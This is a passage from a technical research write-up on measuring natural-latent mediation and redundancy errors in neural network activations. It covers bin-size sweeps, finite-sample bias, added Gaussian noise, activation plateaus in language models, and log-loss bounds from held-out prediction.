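For simple observables, there may be no better latent. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for the best latents over pairs of two-valued variables. When both values were equally likely, the best deterministic latent had almost exactly the error given by the formula. The formula was less tight when the probabilities were far from one half.

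They also bound H(Λ|X1) for any latent Λ computed from the observables X1 and X2 together. Since X1 and X2 determine Λ, H(Λ|X1) is at most H(X2|X1). If H(X2|X1) is near zero, every such latent is nearly redundant, as happened with the photographs.

In the example of two 2k-bit strings that share their first k bits, the shared half has no error as a latent, while the two trivial latents, the constant and the copy of X1, each have an error of k bits. A latent made of the first j shared bits has no redundancy error and a mediation error of k − j bits. A latent made of all k shared bits and m of X1's private bits has no mediation error and a redundancy error of m bits. The worst error therefore falls from k to zero and then rises back to k as bits are added one at a time to get from the constant to the copy.

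A candidate latent therefore needs a clearly lower error than the trivial ones. An error of 0.1 bits is impressive if the best trivial latent has an error of 20 bits, but worthless if that latent's error is 0.08 bits. The comparison is fair only if both errors come from the same observables, bins and sample.

The margin also depends on how much information the candidate carries. By the chain rule,

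I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2,Λ) = I(X1;Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

so a latent with an entropy of 1 bit can lower the mediation error by at most 1 bit. If two paragraphs share 40 bits, a yes-or-no feature leaves at least 39 of them unexplained, however cleanly the network represents it. Most of the single features that researchers find in networks would fail for this reason. They could still be good redundant variables, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to those too.

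### A sweep of bin sizes

Someone who distrusts any one bin size might try many and look for a small error. The table gives the results for the simplest continuous case, in which X1 and X2 are single activations with standard Gaussian distributions and a correlation of 0.866, so their mutual information is 1 bit. The bins have equal width, with one centred on zero, and B1 and B2 are the bin numbers of X1 and X2.

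The second and third columns give the exact values for the binned variables. The next two give the expected plug-in estimates from 50,000 samples, calculated by treating each bin's count as a Poisson variable. The last column is the smaller of the two estimates, which is the estimated error of the best trivial latent. H(B2|B1) equals H(B1|B2) by symmetry.

| Bin width | True I(B1;B2) | True H(B1\|B2) | Estimated I(B1;B2) | Estimated H(B1\|B2) | Best trivial latent, estimated |
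| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.37 | 0.74 | 1.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.37 | 1.03 | 4.34 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 7.69 | 2.40 | 6.28 | 2.40 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 11.01 | 8.23 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 14.33 | 13.50 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 20.98 | 15.58 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

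A meaningless latent passes the test at both ends of the range of bin widths. With bins of width 8, nearly every activation falls in the central bin, so the observables seem to share no information and the constant latent has no error. With bins a millionth wide, nearly every activation is alone in its bin, so each observable seems to determine the other. The copy latent's estimated error is then almost zero, although its true error at that width is 21 bits.

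Coarse bins destroy the dependence, so more data can't recover it. With fine bins, the binned variables still have the right mutual information, but the sample is far too small to estimate it. Geiger describes the same two extremes for information planes, where estimates are near zero when most of the data fall into one bin and near the logarithm of the dataset's size when most points have their own bin.

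For two single activations, some intermediate bin widths give usable estimates. A width of 0.1 gives 1.03 bits, close to the correct value of 1. This usable range disappears quickly as the observables include more neurons. Ten bins for each of ten neurons at each of two places make 10²⁰ joint cells.

The strings have no bins, but a naive test still ranks their latents wrongly. With k = 20, a sample of 50,000 pairs will almost certainly contain no repeated string, so the meaningless copy latent gets an estimated error of 0 instead of its true 20 bits. The shared half, which is the exact natural latent, has only about a million possible values, and a few of those recur in the sample. Whenever two pairs have the same shared half but different private bits, X1 seems to predict X2, and this adds up to an estimated mediation error of about 0.05 bits for the shared half.

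### The direction in which binning moves each error

With unlimited data, binning or otherwise processing each observable separately while keeping the latent Λ fixed cannot increase the mediation error or reduce the deterministic redundancy error.

For mediation, let B1 be the processed version of X1. Adding B1 beside X1 tells nobody anything new, so the chain rule gives

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(B1;X2|Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ,B1) ≥ I(B1;X2|Λ)

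and the same step for X2 completes the argument. For redundancy, someone who sees only the bin number knows no more about Λ than someone who sees the activation, so H(Λ|B1) ≥ H(Λ|X1). Both results still hold if the processing adds noise, provided that the noise for each observable is independent of everything else.

So if B1 determines Λ to within 0.1 bits, X1 does too, and a redundancy error computed from bins is an upper limit on the error for the raw activations. A mediation error computed from bins is only a lower limit, so a large one shows that Λ fails to mediate between the raw activations, but a small one may occur because the bins hide the dependence.

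The word "separately" matters because it is easy to process activations jointly by accident. For example, centring the activations by subtracting the average of X1 and X2 for each image makes them exact negatives of each other, so they become perfectly dependent even if they were independent before. Subtracting a constant fixed in advance doesn't create this dependence.

The rule also applies only if the latent stays the same. If a researcher bins the activations and then recomputes Λ from the bins, the two measurements concern different latents, and the rule doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover the stochastic redundancy error I(Λ;X2|X1), which processing can raise or lower. For example, if X1, X2 and Λ are all the same two fair bits, that error is zero. If processing then keeps only the first bit of X1 and the second bit of X2, the error rises to 1 bit.

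### What a finite sample adds

The direction rule applies to the true errors of the binned variables. Estimating those errors adds a bias that works against the rule for both of them. Plug-in estimates tend to be too high for mutual information, which overstates the mediation error, and too low for entropy, which understates the redundancy error.

Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) explain why in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, using the example of neurons responding to stimuli. A finite sample always has chance irregularities, which make a distribution look less uniform than it is and so lower its estimated entropy. They also make the responses to two stimuli look different when they aren't, and that apparent difference adds to the estimated information.

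If two independent variables have a and b possible values, and n samples cover every combination well, their estimated mutual information is too high by about (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. The conditional version follows from this. A latent value that occurs n times in N samples has weight n/N in the average, which cancels the n in its bias. Each of the c latent values therefore adds the same amount, however common it is, and the total bias of the mediation error is about

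(a − 1)(b − 1)c / (2N ln 2) bits

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves this formula for a measure of classifier fairness that is the same conditional mutual information.

With 10 bins for each observable, 10 latent values and 10,000 samples, the bias is 810/13,863, or 0.058 bits, which is what a perfect mediator would score on average. According to *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026), 2n times the estimate in nats (units of 1/ln 2 bits) approximately follows a chi-square distribution when the variables are independent. The paper's simulations with two-valued variables came within about 5% of the predicted mean with 50 samples. Adding up ten latent values gives 810 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of only 0.003 bits, so repeating the experiment would give nearly the same wrong answer each time.

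The bias also distorts comparisons between latents. It is proportional to c, so in this example it is only 0.006 bits for the constant latent, a tenth of the bias for the ten-valued one. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare simple descriptions of neural activity with complex ones. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found that the bias was much larger for synergy (the information available only from several neurons together) than for redundancy (the information they have in common). Uncorrected estimates can therefore make a group of neurons seem to carry information that no neuron has alone.

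Subtracting the bias given by the formula works only when every possible combination occurs many times. Ince and colleagues found in one simulation that the bias became negligible at about 32 samples per stimulus for every possible response. At that ratio, the example above would need 32,000 samples, and the formula would still give a bias of 0.018 bits.

Outside this range, the formula can give absurd answers. With 100 equally likely bins for each observable instead of 10, and everything else unchanged, it predicts a bias of 7.1 bits. The estimate cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and for a perfect mediator it would be about 3.3 bits. Subtracting 7.1 bits would give a negative mediation error, which is impossible.

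A common adjustment is to count only the combinations that occur in the data, and *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) uses an effective number of degrees of freedom when some combinations are missing. But Ince and colleagues note that the observed count is too low in a small sample. They describe other methods, such as recomputing the estimate on halves and quarters of the data and extrapolating to an infinite sample. This extrapolation again assumes that the sample is fairly large.

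*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four standard corrections to estimates of the information that a network's internal state carries about the class of an input. When the data were so sparse that the number of distinct states was more than 90% of the number of samples, the Miller–Madow correction, which is based on a formula like the one above, subtracted 5.4 bits on average and gave negative information. The other three corrections, which are more sophisticated, subtracted less than 0.1 bits on average and left the estimate at its ceiling. When nearly every sample is unique, the counts contain almost nothing that a correction could use.

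The errors from binning and from finite-sample bias can partly cancel. In the sweep, the constant latent's true mediation error before binning is 1 bit. Binning brings the estimate down to 0.74 bits at a bin width of 1, while sampling bias raises it to 2.40 bits at a width of 0.01. A researcher who doesn't know which effect is larger can't treat the estimate as an upper or lower bound on the true error.

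Ince and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimate for testing whether a dependence exists, because corrections add variance and make the test less sensitive. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem uses the size of the error, so the estimate's bias can't be ignored here.

### Choosing a discretization

Even with unlimited data, researchers have to decide which activations count as the same, and the resulting number measures something different under each definition.

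**Equal-width bins** measure what two places share at a fixed resolution in the layer's own units, so rescaling a layer changes the measured errors even when a later layer undoes the rescaling. As Lorenzen and colleagues point out, the measured information also can't exceed d log₂ m bits for a layer of d neurons with m bins each. With 30 bins per neuron, that is at most 9.8 bits for a layer of two neurons, so in the 2017 experiments such a layer would have seemed to lose at least 2.2 of the input's 12 bits whatever its weights were.

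**Equal-mass bins**, each with the same share of the data, remove the dependence on units. They capture only the rank order of the activations in a particular dataset, so cubing every activation leaves the result unchanged. Chelombiev and colleagues favoured such adaptive bins because the same procedure works for any activation function. But ranks don't reflect size, so a neuron whose activations vary by a millionth gets as many bins as one that dominates the output. The bin edges also move whenever the dataset changes, so a researcher comparing two datasets should set the edges on one and reuse them for the other.

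Both methods usually bin each neuron separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a pair of neurons has two equally likely activation vectors, (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), and the bins are 0.8 wide and centred on zero. Both vectors fall in the central cell, so the binned information is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the vectors into (0.42, 0) and (−0.42, 0), which fall in different cells, so the binned information is 1 bit. If the next operation is a matrix multiplication, changing its weights could undo the rotation and leave the network's output the same. Binning each neuron separately makes more sense where an activation function acts on the neurons one at a time, because the network's computation then depends on those axes too.

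Testing only a few neurons keeps the number of cells manageable. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned entropy of individual units in one layer of their digit network gradually fell during training, a change they couldn't see in the binned entropy of the whole layer. But by the direction rule, a small mediation error between a few neurons doesn't show that the error between the full layers is small.

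**Learned codebooks** replace a whole activation vector with the nearest of K reference vectors, which an algorithm such as k-means chooses to fit the data. The test then measures information about which cluster an activation belongs to. Ordinary distances don't change under rotation, so the choice of axes no longer matters, although stretching one direction can still change the clusters. The big advantage is that the researcher chooses K. With 10 latent values and 50,000 samples, the formula gives a bias of 0.03 bits for 16 reference vectors per observable and 0.57 bits for 64. A codebook that small surely discards most of what a wide layer contains, so it suits redundancy, where losing information makes the test more conservative, much better than mediation.

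In a ReLU network, every neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the network is an affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) over each region of inputs with the same on-off pattern. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* uses these regions in place of bins, so no bins have to be chosen. Across 75 small networks, its estimates of information about the class had a correlation of 0.91 with those from uniform binning and 0.92 with those from k-means.

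Using regions leads to the same shortage of data. On handwritten digits reduced to between 2 and 20 input dimensions, networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons had so many regions that the estimate came close to the maximum of 3.32 bits. Merging regions in which the network computes nearly the same linear function helped for layers of 15 neurons but not for layers of 50. Merging also reintroduced an adjustable setting, the tolerance for how similar the functions must be. Changing it within its recommended range changed some estimates by as much as 0.3 bits.

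In a more worrying control experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained a network with three layers of 25 neurons on randomly shuffled labels so that it could not learn the real classes. Its accuracy on those classes was 15.9%, yet its regions still carried an estimated 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits about them. Inputs of the same class lie near one another, so any sufficiently fine division of the input space carries information about the class. A test for natural latents needs the same kind of control, since two patches of an untrained network could easily seem to share structure that comes from the images alone.

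Using regions as observables adds a complication, because the on-off pattern in the paper covers every layer up to the one under study. Beyond the first layer, the current activations don't generally determine this full pattern, so the direction rule doesn't apply to it. The rule does apply to the on-off pattern of the current layer alone, which is a coarse binning of that layer's activations.

Low-precision arithmetic, as in the 256-value networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, gives the most defensible discretization, because the measurement describes the network as it runs. Rounding an ordinary network's activations after training can give the same number of bins, but the measurement then describes a coarser copy of the network. Even in a low-precision network, a layer of 100 neurons with 256 values each has 256¹⁰⁰ possible states, so 50,000 photographs will probably each produce a different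 one, and the row number will again be a perfect natural latent.

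## Adding noise so that the errors are finite

Adding noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, which has much the same effect as making them identical by binning, but without bin edges. A researcher adds a random number to each coordinate of X1 and X2, usually from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of these numbers is the noise scale σ.

Suppose the activations at two places in a network both determine the average brightness of an image exactly. They then agree on infinitely many digits of it, so I(X1;X2) is infinite, and so is the mediation error of any latent that gives the brightness only roughly. The infinity comes from exact agreement on a continuous quantity, which is likely when both places can depend on the whole input. Ordinary correlation doesn't cause it, and the pair of activations with a correlation of 0.866 shares just 1 bit even without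 noise. Noise hides the later digits, which makes the information finite. If a signal has variance 1, a noisy copy carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits about it, or 3.3 bits at σ = 0.1.

X1 and X2 now stand for the noisy activations, so changing σ changes both the observables and the errors.

### One signal, two noisy copies

The simplest case has an exact solution. Let the latent S be a Gaussian signal with variance 1, and let X1 = S + Z1 and X2 = S + Z2, where Z1 and Z2 are independent Gaussian noise of scale σ. X1 and X2 differ from S only by independent noise, so they are independent given S and the mediation error is zero.

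For redundancy, compare how uncertain X2 is with and without S. Someone who knows S is unsure only of Z2, which has variance σ². Someone who knows X1 is also unsure of S, with a remaining variance of σ²/(1+σ²). For Gaussian variables, the information is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances:

I(S;X2|X1) = ½ log₂( [σ²/(1+σ²) + σ²] / σ² ) = ½ log₂( (2+σ²)/(1+σ²) )

As the noise vanishes, this error approaches 0.5 bits instead of zero. When σ is small, the variance of X2 given X1 is about twice its variance given S, because X1 adds its own noise. Halving the variance removes half a bit of uncertainty, however small σ is. The exact bias of Carol's coin had a stochastic error of half a bit for the same reason. The error is zero only when σ = 0, because X1 then equals S.

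The information that the two copies share grows as σ shrinks, from 0.21 bits at σ = 1 to 2.83 bits at σ = 0.1 and 6.14 bits at σ = 0.01. At σ = 1, the redundancy error of S is 0.29 bits, so the constant latent, with a mediation error of 0.21 bits, has the smaller worst error. At σ = 0.01, the error of S is larger, at 0.50 bits, but S accounts for all 6.14 shared bits. An error is therefore hard to interpret without the shared information at the same σ.

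Nor is there a better exact mediator than S. Information theorists have studied a closely related quantity, Wyner's common information, which is the smallest I(X1,X2;Λ) that any exact mediator can have. *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) proves that for two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ it equals ½ log((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)), and a common signal plus independent noises achieves it. The chain rule connects this quantity to the errors of a natural latent:

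I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ)

Subtracting the shared information shows that the two redundancy errors must total at least log₂(1+ρ) bits when the mediation error is zero. S attains this minimum, which is nearly 1 bit when ρ is close to 1.

*Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) studies the same three errors together for a problem in cryptography. It points out that a suitable latent can always make any two of the errors zero, so a test has to look at all three. Its results cover variables with finitely many values. For Gaussian variables, *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) gives a formula for how far Wyner's quantity can fall when some mediation error is allowed. If the mediation error is ½ log₂(1/(1−α²)), the formula implies that the two redundancy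 errors sum to at least log₂((1+ρ)/(1+α)).

Balancing the errors shows that, at σ = 0.1, every latent has at least one error of 0.205 bits or more. This lower bound rises to only 0.21 bits as σ approaches zero. Sula and Gastpar also show that Gaussian vectors split into independent pairs of coordinates whose contributions add up. For two places that share 100 such signals, the lower bound is therefore about 20 bits, out of 283 bits of shared information. Requiring every error to be below 1 bit there would reject every latent.

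### Rounding the signal

Adding noise to the observables doesn't make the deterministic redundancy error finite, because H(S|X1) is infinite at every σ above zero, as it was for the exact bias of Carol's coin. A finite value requires a discrete latent, which a researcher can get by rounding S.

The table gives the errors at σ = 0.1 when Λ is the number of the interval that contains S. The intervals have equal width, and one is centred on zero. The two redundancy errors of each kind are equal by symmetry.

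| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Deterministic redundancy error (bits) | Stochastic redundancy error (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| S rounded to width 2 | 1.76 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| S rounded to width 1 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| S rounded to width 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| S rounded to width 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Exact S | 0 | infinite | 0.50 |

Given X1, the interval containing S is uncertain only when S is near an edge. Wide intervals have few edges, so they are easy to identify from X1, but S still varies within each one, and both observables reflect that variation. Narrow intervals remove this shared variation, but they put almost every value of S near an edge, which makes the interval hard to identify.

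The mediation and deterministic errors are both 0.49 bits at a width of about 0.53. Reducing σ further doesn't lower this error, because the best width stays at about five times the noise scale.

### What the slope reveals

If a latent leaves out one of the signals that X1 and X2 share, its mediation error includes the mutual information between the two noisy copies of that signal, which is about log₂(1/σ) − ½ bits for small σ. If the latent leaves out d such signals, its mediation error grows like d log₂(1/σ), so each halving of σ adds about d bits.

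If a latent omits a discrete variable instead, its mediation error levels off as σ shrinks. Suppose one latent omits a label with 16 equally likely values and another omits one continuous signal. The first has an error of 4 bits at any σ small enough to leave the label readable, while the second has an error of 2.83 bits at σ = 0.1 and 6.14 bits at σ = 0.01. Which latent has the lower error depends on σ, but the slope of the error against log₂(1/σ) shows which kind of variable each one omits, since it is zero for the label and one for the continuous signal.

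Work on information dimension supports this reading. *On the Information Dimension of Multivariate Gaussian Processes* (2017) gives Alfréd Rényi's definition, which is the limit of H/log m as m grows, where H is the entropy of the variable after rounding to a grid of spacing 1/m. A discrete variable has dimension 0, and a continuous variable with k coordinates typically has dimension k. Multiplying the variable by a constant doesn't change its dimension, so rescaling a layer can't change the limiting slope, although it changes the error at every fixed σ.

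The same dimension determines how fast the information grows as Gaussian noise shrinks. *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching* (2026) finds that the information a noisy observation carries about Gaussian data of rank k grows with slope k/2 against the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio is proportional to 1/σ², so the slope against log(1/σ) is k. *α-Mutual Information for the Gaussian Noise Channel* (2026) notes that the information about a discrete variable levels off at the variable's entropy. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* makes the same contrast between finite-valued and Gaussian inputs.

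Those results concern the mutual information between a signal and one noisy copy, whereas mediation concerns the mutual information between two noisy copies. The two quantities differ by I(S;X2|X1), which is at most half a bit per coordinate for any distribution of S, because X2 equals X1 plus the difference of two noise terms. Since this gap is bounded, both quantities have the same limiting slope.

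Some distributions have no well-defined dimension. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes one for which the local slope oscillates forever between about 0.62 and 0.64. This hardly matters for a test that only needs to distinguish a dimension of 0 from a dimension of 1 or 50.

Imperfect agreement between the two places matters more. If each place's copy of S also has private variation of scale 0.1, lowering σ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds less than 0.01 bits. The slope near a given σ therefore counts the missing dimensions on which the two places agree to within about σ. The slope can fall to zero when the noise becomes smaller than the disagreement between the places, so a researcher should report the range of σ along with the slope.

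### Where the noise comes from

The easiest method is to record a trained network's activations and add noise afterwards, as Saxe and colleagues did for some of their information planes. The network never runs with this noise, so the researcher alone chooses σ.

Goldfeld and colleagues instead put noise into the network's operation. They required the noise to be intrinsic to the network, so that the measured information would reflect what the network had learned, and equally large in every direction, so that the results would be comparable with binning. They also required the noisy networks to resemble those that people train in practice. At small noise scales, the hidden activations of their noisy digit networks stayed close in direction to those of the noise-free network. They recommend tuning the noise scale for accuracy on held-out data, but they sometimes raised it because less noise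 requires more samples.

For a version of the small 2017 network, their error bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee accuracy to within 10% of the plotted range. They used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the result. The number required grows exponentially with the number of neurons, although knowing the noise distribution also makes upper bounds possible.

Networks trained with dropout already contain randomness, because this common method switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. However, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) prove in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that the information about a continuous input generally stays infinite. Their proof uses the chance that dropout leaves every neuron on. In a layer of 128 neurons, each dropped with probability 0.2, this happens about four times in ten trillion, but the information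 is infinite in those cases, which makes the average infinite.

Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1. Adilova and colleagues prove that this makes the mutual information finite under mild conditions, such as bounded inputs. Binning remained unreliable even with dropout. In one image network, their estimate showed clear compression during training, but the binned estimate did not. Practitioners also normally turn dropout off after training, so even a finite value would describe the noisy network used in training rather than the deployed one.

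Sampling from a language model doesn't add noise to its activations either. The model chooses each token at random, but its activations are an exact function of the tokens so far. There are finitely many texts of limited length, so the information is finite, but the row-number problem returns when the activations identify the whole text.

Whatever its source, the noise at the two places should be independent. Suppose X1 and X2 share noise of scale ν in addition to their separate noises of scale σ. The mediation error of S is then 0.21 bits if ν equals σ and 2.83 bits if ν is ten times σ. If the two places receive only the shared noise, the error is infinite. A researcher can introduce shared noise by accident, by reusing one set of random numbers or by adding noise to the image before it reaches both patches.

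In the networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, noise from an early layer can reach several places in a later one, so some shared noise is unavoidable. That noise is a real part of what those places have in common, and a mediator has to include it.

### Plateaus around real activations

If small changes to an activation barely affect later layers, the size of those changes might supply a natural value for σ. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found signs of this in GPT-2 small. They rotated an activation from an early layer in random directions while keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately.

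Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, extended this to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one from each of the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Aya families. They usually rotated the activation of a prompt's last token at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 five-token prompts. They defined the edge of the plateau as the angle at which the change passed a threshold.

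The researchers tested whether the models treat meaningful directions differently from arbitrary ones. For meaningful directions, they took differences between the average activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations towards pairs of directions and towards mixtures of each pair, and fitted an exponent p to the shape of the plateau's edge. A value of 2 means a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a single direction, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, and a larger value means the activations have to be rotated further towards the mixture.

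In Gemma-2-9B, the exponent averaged 2.42 for the meaningful directions (median 2.30) and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control direction. The other five models also gave values above 2 for meaningful directions. The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to move the activation only about 5% further.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped the space between plateaus in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation around a circle and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. Real activations were in regions where the output changed slowly, which they call basins, and a barrier of rapid change usually separated two real activations. Artificial activations with matching statistics tended to share one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished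 real pairs from artificial ones with scores between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. English, Chinese and Greek text also occupied separate basins in Llama.

### Could plateau width set the noise scale?

Setting σ by its effect on the output would answer one of Saxe and colleagues' objections. With noise of a fixed size, rescaling a network's middle value changes the measured information even when a later weight undoes the rescaling. If the researcher instead sets σ so that the noise disturbs the output by a fixed amount, a middle value ten times as large gets noise ten times as large, so the measured information stays the same.

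But a plateau's width depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to use one threshold for every direction and gave up, because the effect on the model's predictions differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions. If the effect grows with the square of the displacement, the widths differ by a factor of roughly eight. In one of their examples, a rotation of only 20 degrees along the gender direction made Gemma write about a woman. Noise of equal size in every direction would be too large for some directions and needlessly small for others. A better noise model would be narrower along sensitive directions, which means estimating a whole covariance matrix instead of one number.

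The edge of a plateau also depends on how large a change the researcher is willing to ignore. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that a perturbation in a language model decays exponentially over later layers. Shrinking a difference doesn't erase it, as the information bottleneck debate showed, so the researcher still has to choose a tolerance. A tolerance for changes in the model's predictions is at least easier to interpret than a distance in activation space. Many of these experiments also perturb the last token of a short prompt, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would use the small differences in a later paragraph.

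Activations still identify their inputs even with noise as wide as a plateau. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, a 40-degree rotation corresponds to independent noise in each coordinate with a scale of about 3% of the activation's total length. Two activations at right angles are then 47 noise scales apart. If the activations of 50,000 texts were all at least 10 noise scales apart, picking the nearest clean activation would identify the wrong text at most 1.4% of the time, so the row number would still be an almost perfect natural latent of the dataset.

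Plateau experiments can therefore narrow the range of σ and may suggest which directions need less noise, but they can't determine its value. The basins may be more useful for rounding than for choosing σ. If a network treats all activations in a basin alike, the basin's label is a discrete candidate for Λ whose boundaries come from the network.

### The noised network and the original

In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) object that adding bins or noise only for the measurement creates a mismatch with the network under study. The result then depends on a bin size or noise level that isn't part of the network. The same objection applies to natural latents, since an error that is small for the noisy activations might not be small for the original ones.

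A researcher can check a noise scale by running the network with the noise and confirming that its outputs stay the same. This rules out noise that is far too large, but it leaves a wide range of scales, and the mediation error depends on which one the researcher picks. The digit network of Goldfeld and colleagues was about equally accurate at noise scales of 0.05 and 0.1, but halving the noise adds about 1 bit of mediation error for every shared dimension that a latent misses.

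Reporting the whole curve avoids having to choose one σ, and the curve's slope gives information that the result at a single σ can't. Applying Wentworth and Lorell's theorem still requires numbers, but a researcher can apply it at each σ, with the noisy activations as the observables on which Alice and Bob agree.

Training the network with the noise removes the mismatch, because the noisy activations are then the network's real activations. This is the cleanest solution for a small experiment. For an existing language model, it would mean training another model, whose latents might differ from the original's. Adilova and colleagues also note that people rarely use networks with additive noise in practice.

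The objection is also weaker for redundancy than for mediation. Adding independent noise at each place processes the observables separately, so by the direction rule, a small deterministic redundancy error on the noisy activations carries over to the clean ones, as long as Λ comes from the clean activations and stays fixed. A small mediation error on the noisy activations does not carry over to the clean ones.

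## Testing redundancy by prediction

Redundancy requires each observable to nearly determine the latent, so a researcher can test it by predicting the latent from each observable. The researcher chooses a Λ with finitely many values, such as a cluster label, trains a predictor on X1 alone, and scores it on held-out inputs. The log loss on those inputs is an upper bound on the deterministic redundancy error H(Λ|X1), up to sampling error. The researcher does not need to bin the activations or add noise to them, because H(Λ|X1) is finite however precisely X1 is recorded.

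### A bound that errs in one direction

For each input, the predictor gives every possible value of Λ a probability q. The log loss is the average of −log q for the values that actually occur. If p is the true conditional probability, then −log q = −log p + log(p/q), and averaging both sides gives

log loss = H(Λ|X1) + D(p||q) ≥ H(Λ|X1)

where D(p||q) is the KL divergence averaged over X1, which cannot be negative. A poor predictor can therefore make a good latent look bad, but it can't make a bad latent look good, apart from luck in the held-out sample.

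Carol's coin shows how large the gap can be. Suppose we predict the median of the first batch from the second. The two medians disagree about 1.8% of the time. A predictor that uses only which side won the second batch, and always gives that side a probability of 98.2%, has a log loss of 0.13 bits. A predictor that uses the exact number of heads can assign a probability near 100% after a lopsided batch and one closer to 50% after a close batch, which lowers the loss to the true value of 0.058 bits. Both losses are valid upper bounds on the true value.

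Testing on held-out data also rules out the meaningless latents that passed the naive test. A coin toss recorded once for each of 50,000 photographs had a redundancy error of zero in that dataset. On new photographs with new tosses, no predictor can average less than 1 bit of loss. The row number, another of these latents, isn't defined for new photographs.

The predictor doesn't have to use the whole layer. The direction rule for processed observables implies that an upper bound obtained from ten neurons, or from a coarsely binned copy of the activations, also holds for the full activations.

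### A certificate from 100,000 samples

The bound applies to the true average loss, but a researcher can only measure the average over a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, if n independent losses all lie in a range of width R, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than R√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.

The range has to be finite, but a predictor that gives zero probability to something that happens has an infinite loss. Clipping fixes this. For a binary Λ, the researcher forces every probability to lie between 0.001 and 0.999, so each loss is between 0.0014 and 9.97 bits. With 100,000 held-out samples and 95% confidence, the margin is

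9.96 × √(ln 20 / 200,000) = 0.039 bits

A measured loss of 0.10 bits would then give an upper bound of 0.14 bits on H(Λ|X1). Redundancy requires the same bound on H(Λ|X2). If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, which takes a margin of 0.043 bits, both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance the losses could have given their range. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses their measured variance instead. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time and always assigns 99% probability to its answer, this lowers the margin from 0.039 to about 0.007 bits with the same samples.

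The guarantee requires the researcher to fix the predictor before looking at the held-out losses. Picking the best of 100 predictors on the same held-out set raises the Hoeffding margin to 0.061 bits, since any of the 100 might have done well by chance. The samples also have to be independent, so a thousand pairs of patches from one photograph don't count as a thousand samples. The guarantee covers only the kind of input that the researcher sampled.

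### From accuracy to bits

Many published experiments report accuracy instead of log loss. Fano's inequality converts an error rate e, for a latent with K possible values, into a bound:

H(Λ|X1) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With 99% accuracy over 1000 values, the bound is 0.081 + 0.100, or 0.18 bits.

Fano's inequality is a special case of the log loss bound. Any guesser with error rate e can be turned into a predictor that gives the guess probability 1 − e and divides the remaining e equally among the other K − 1 values. This predictor's log loss equals the right-hand side of the inequality. The inequality therefore doesn't account for which guesses are less certain, which is why accuracy alone gave 0.13 bits for Carol's median instead of 0.058.

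Accuracy has sampling error too. If the 99% comes from 100 mistakes in 10,000 trials, the true error rate could be nearly 1.2% at 95% confidence, which raises the bound to 0.21 bits.

### Rare features

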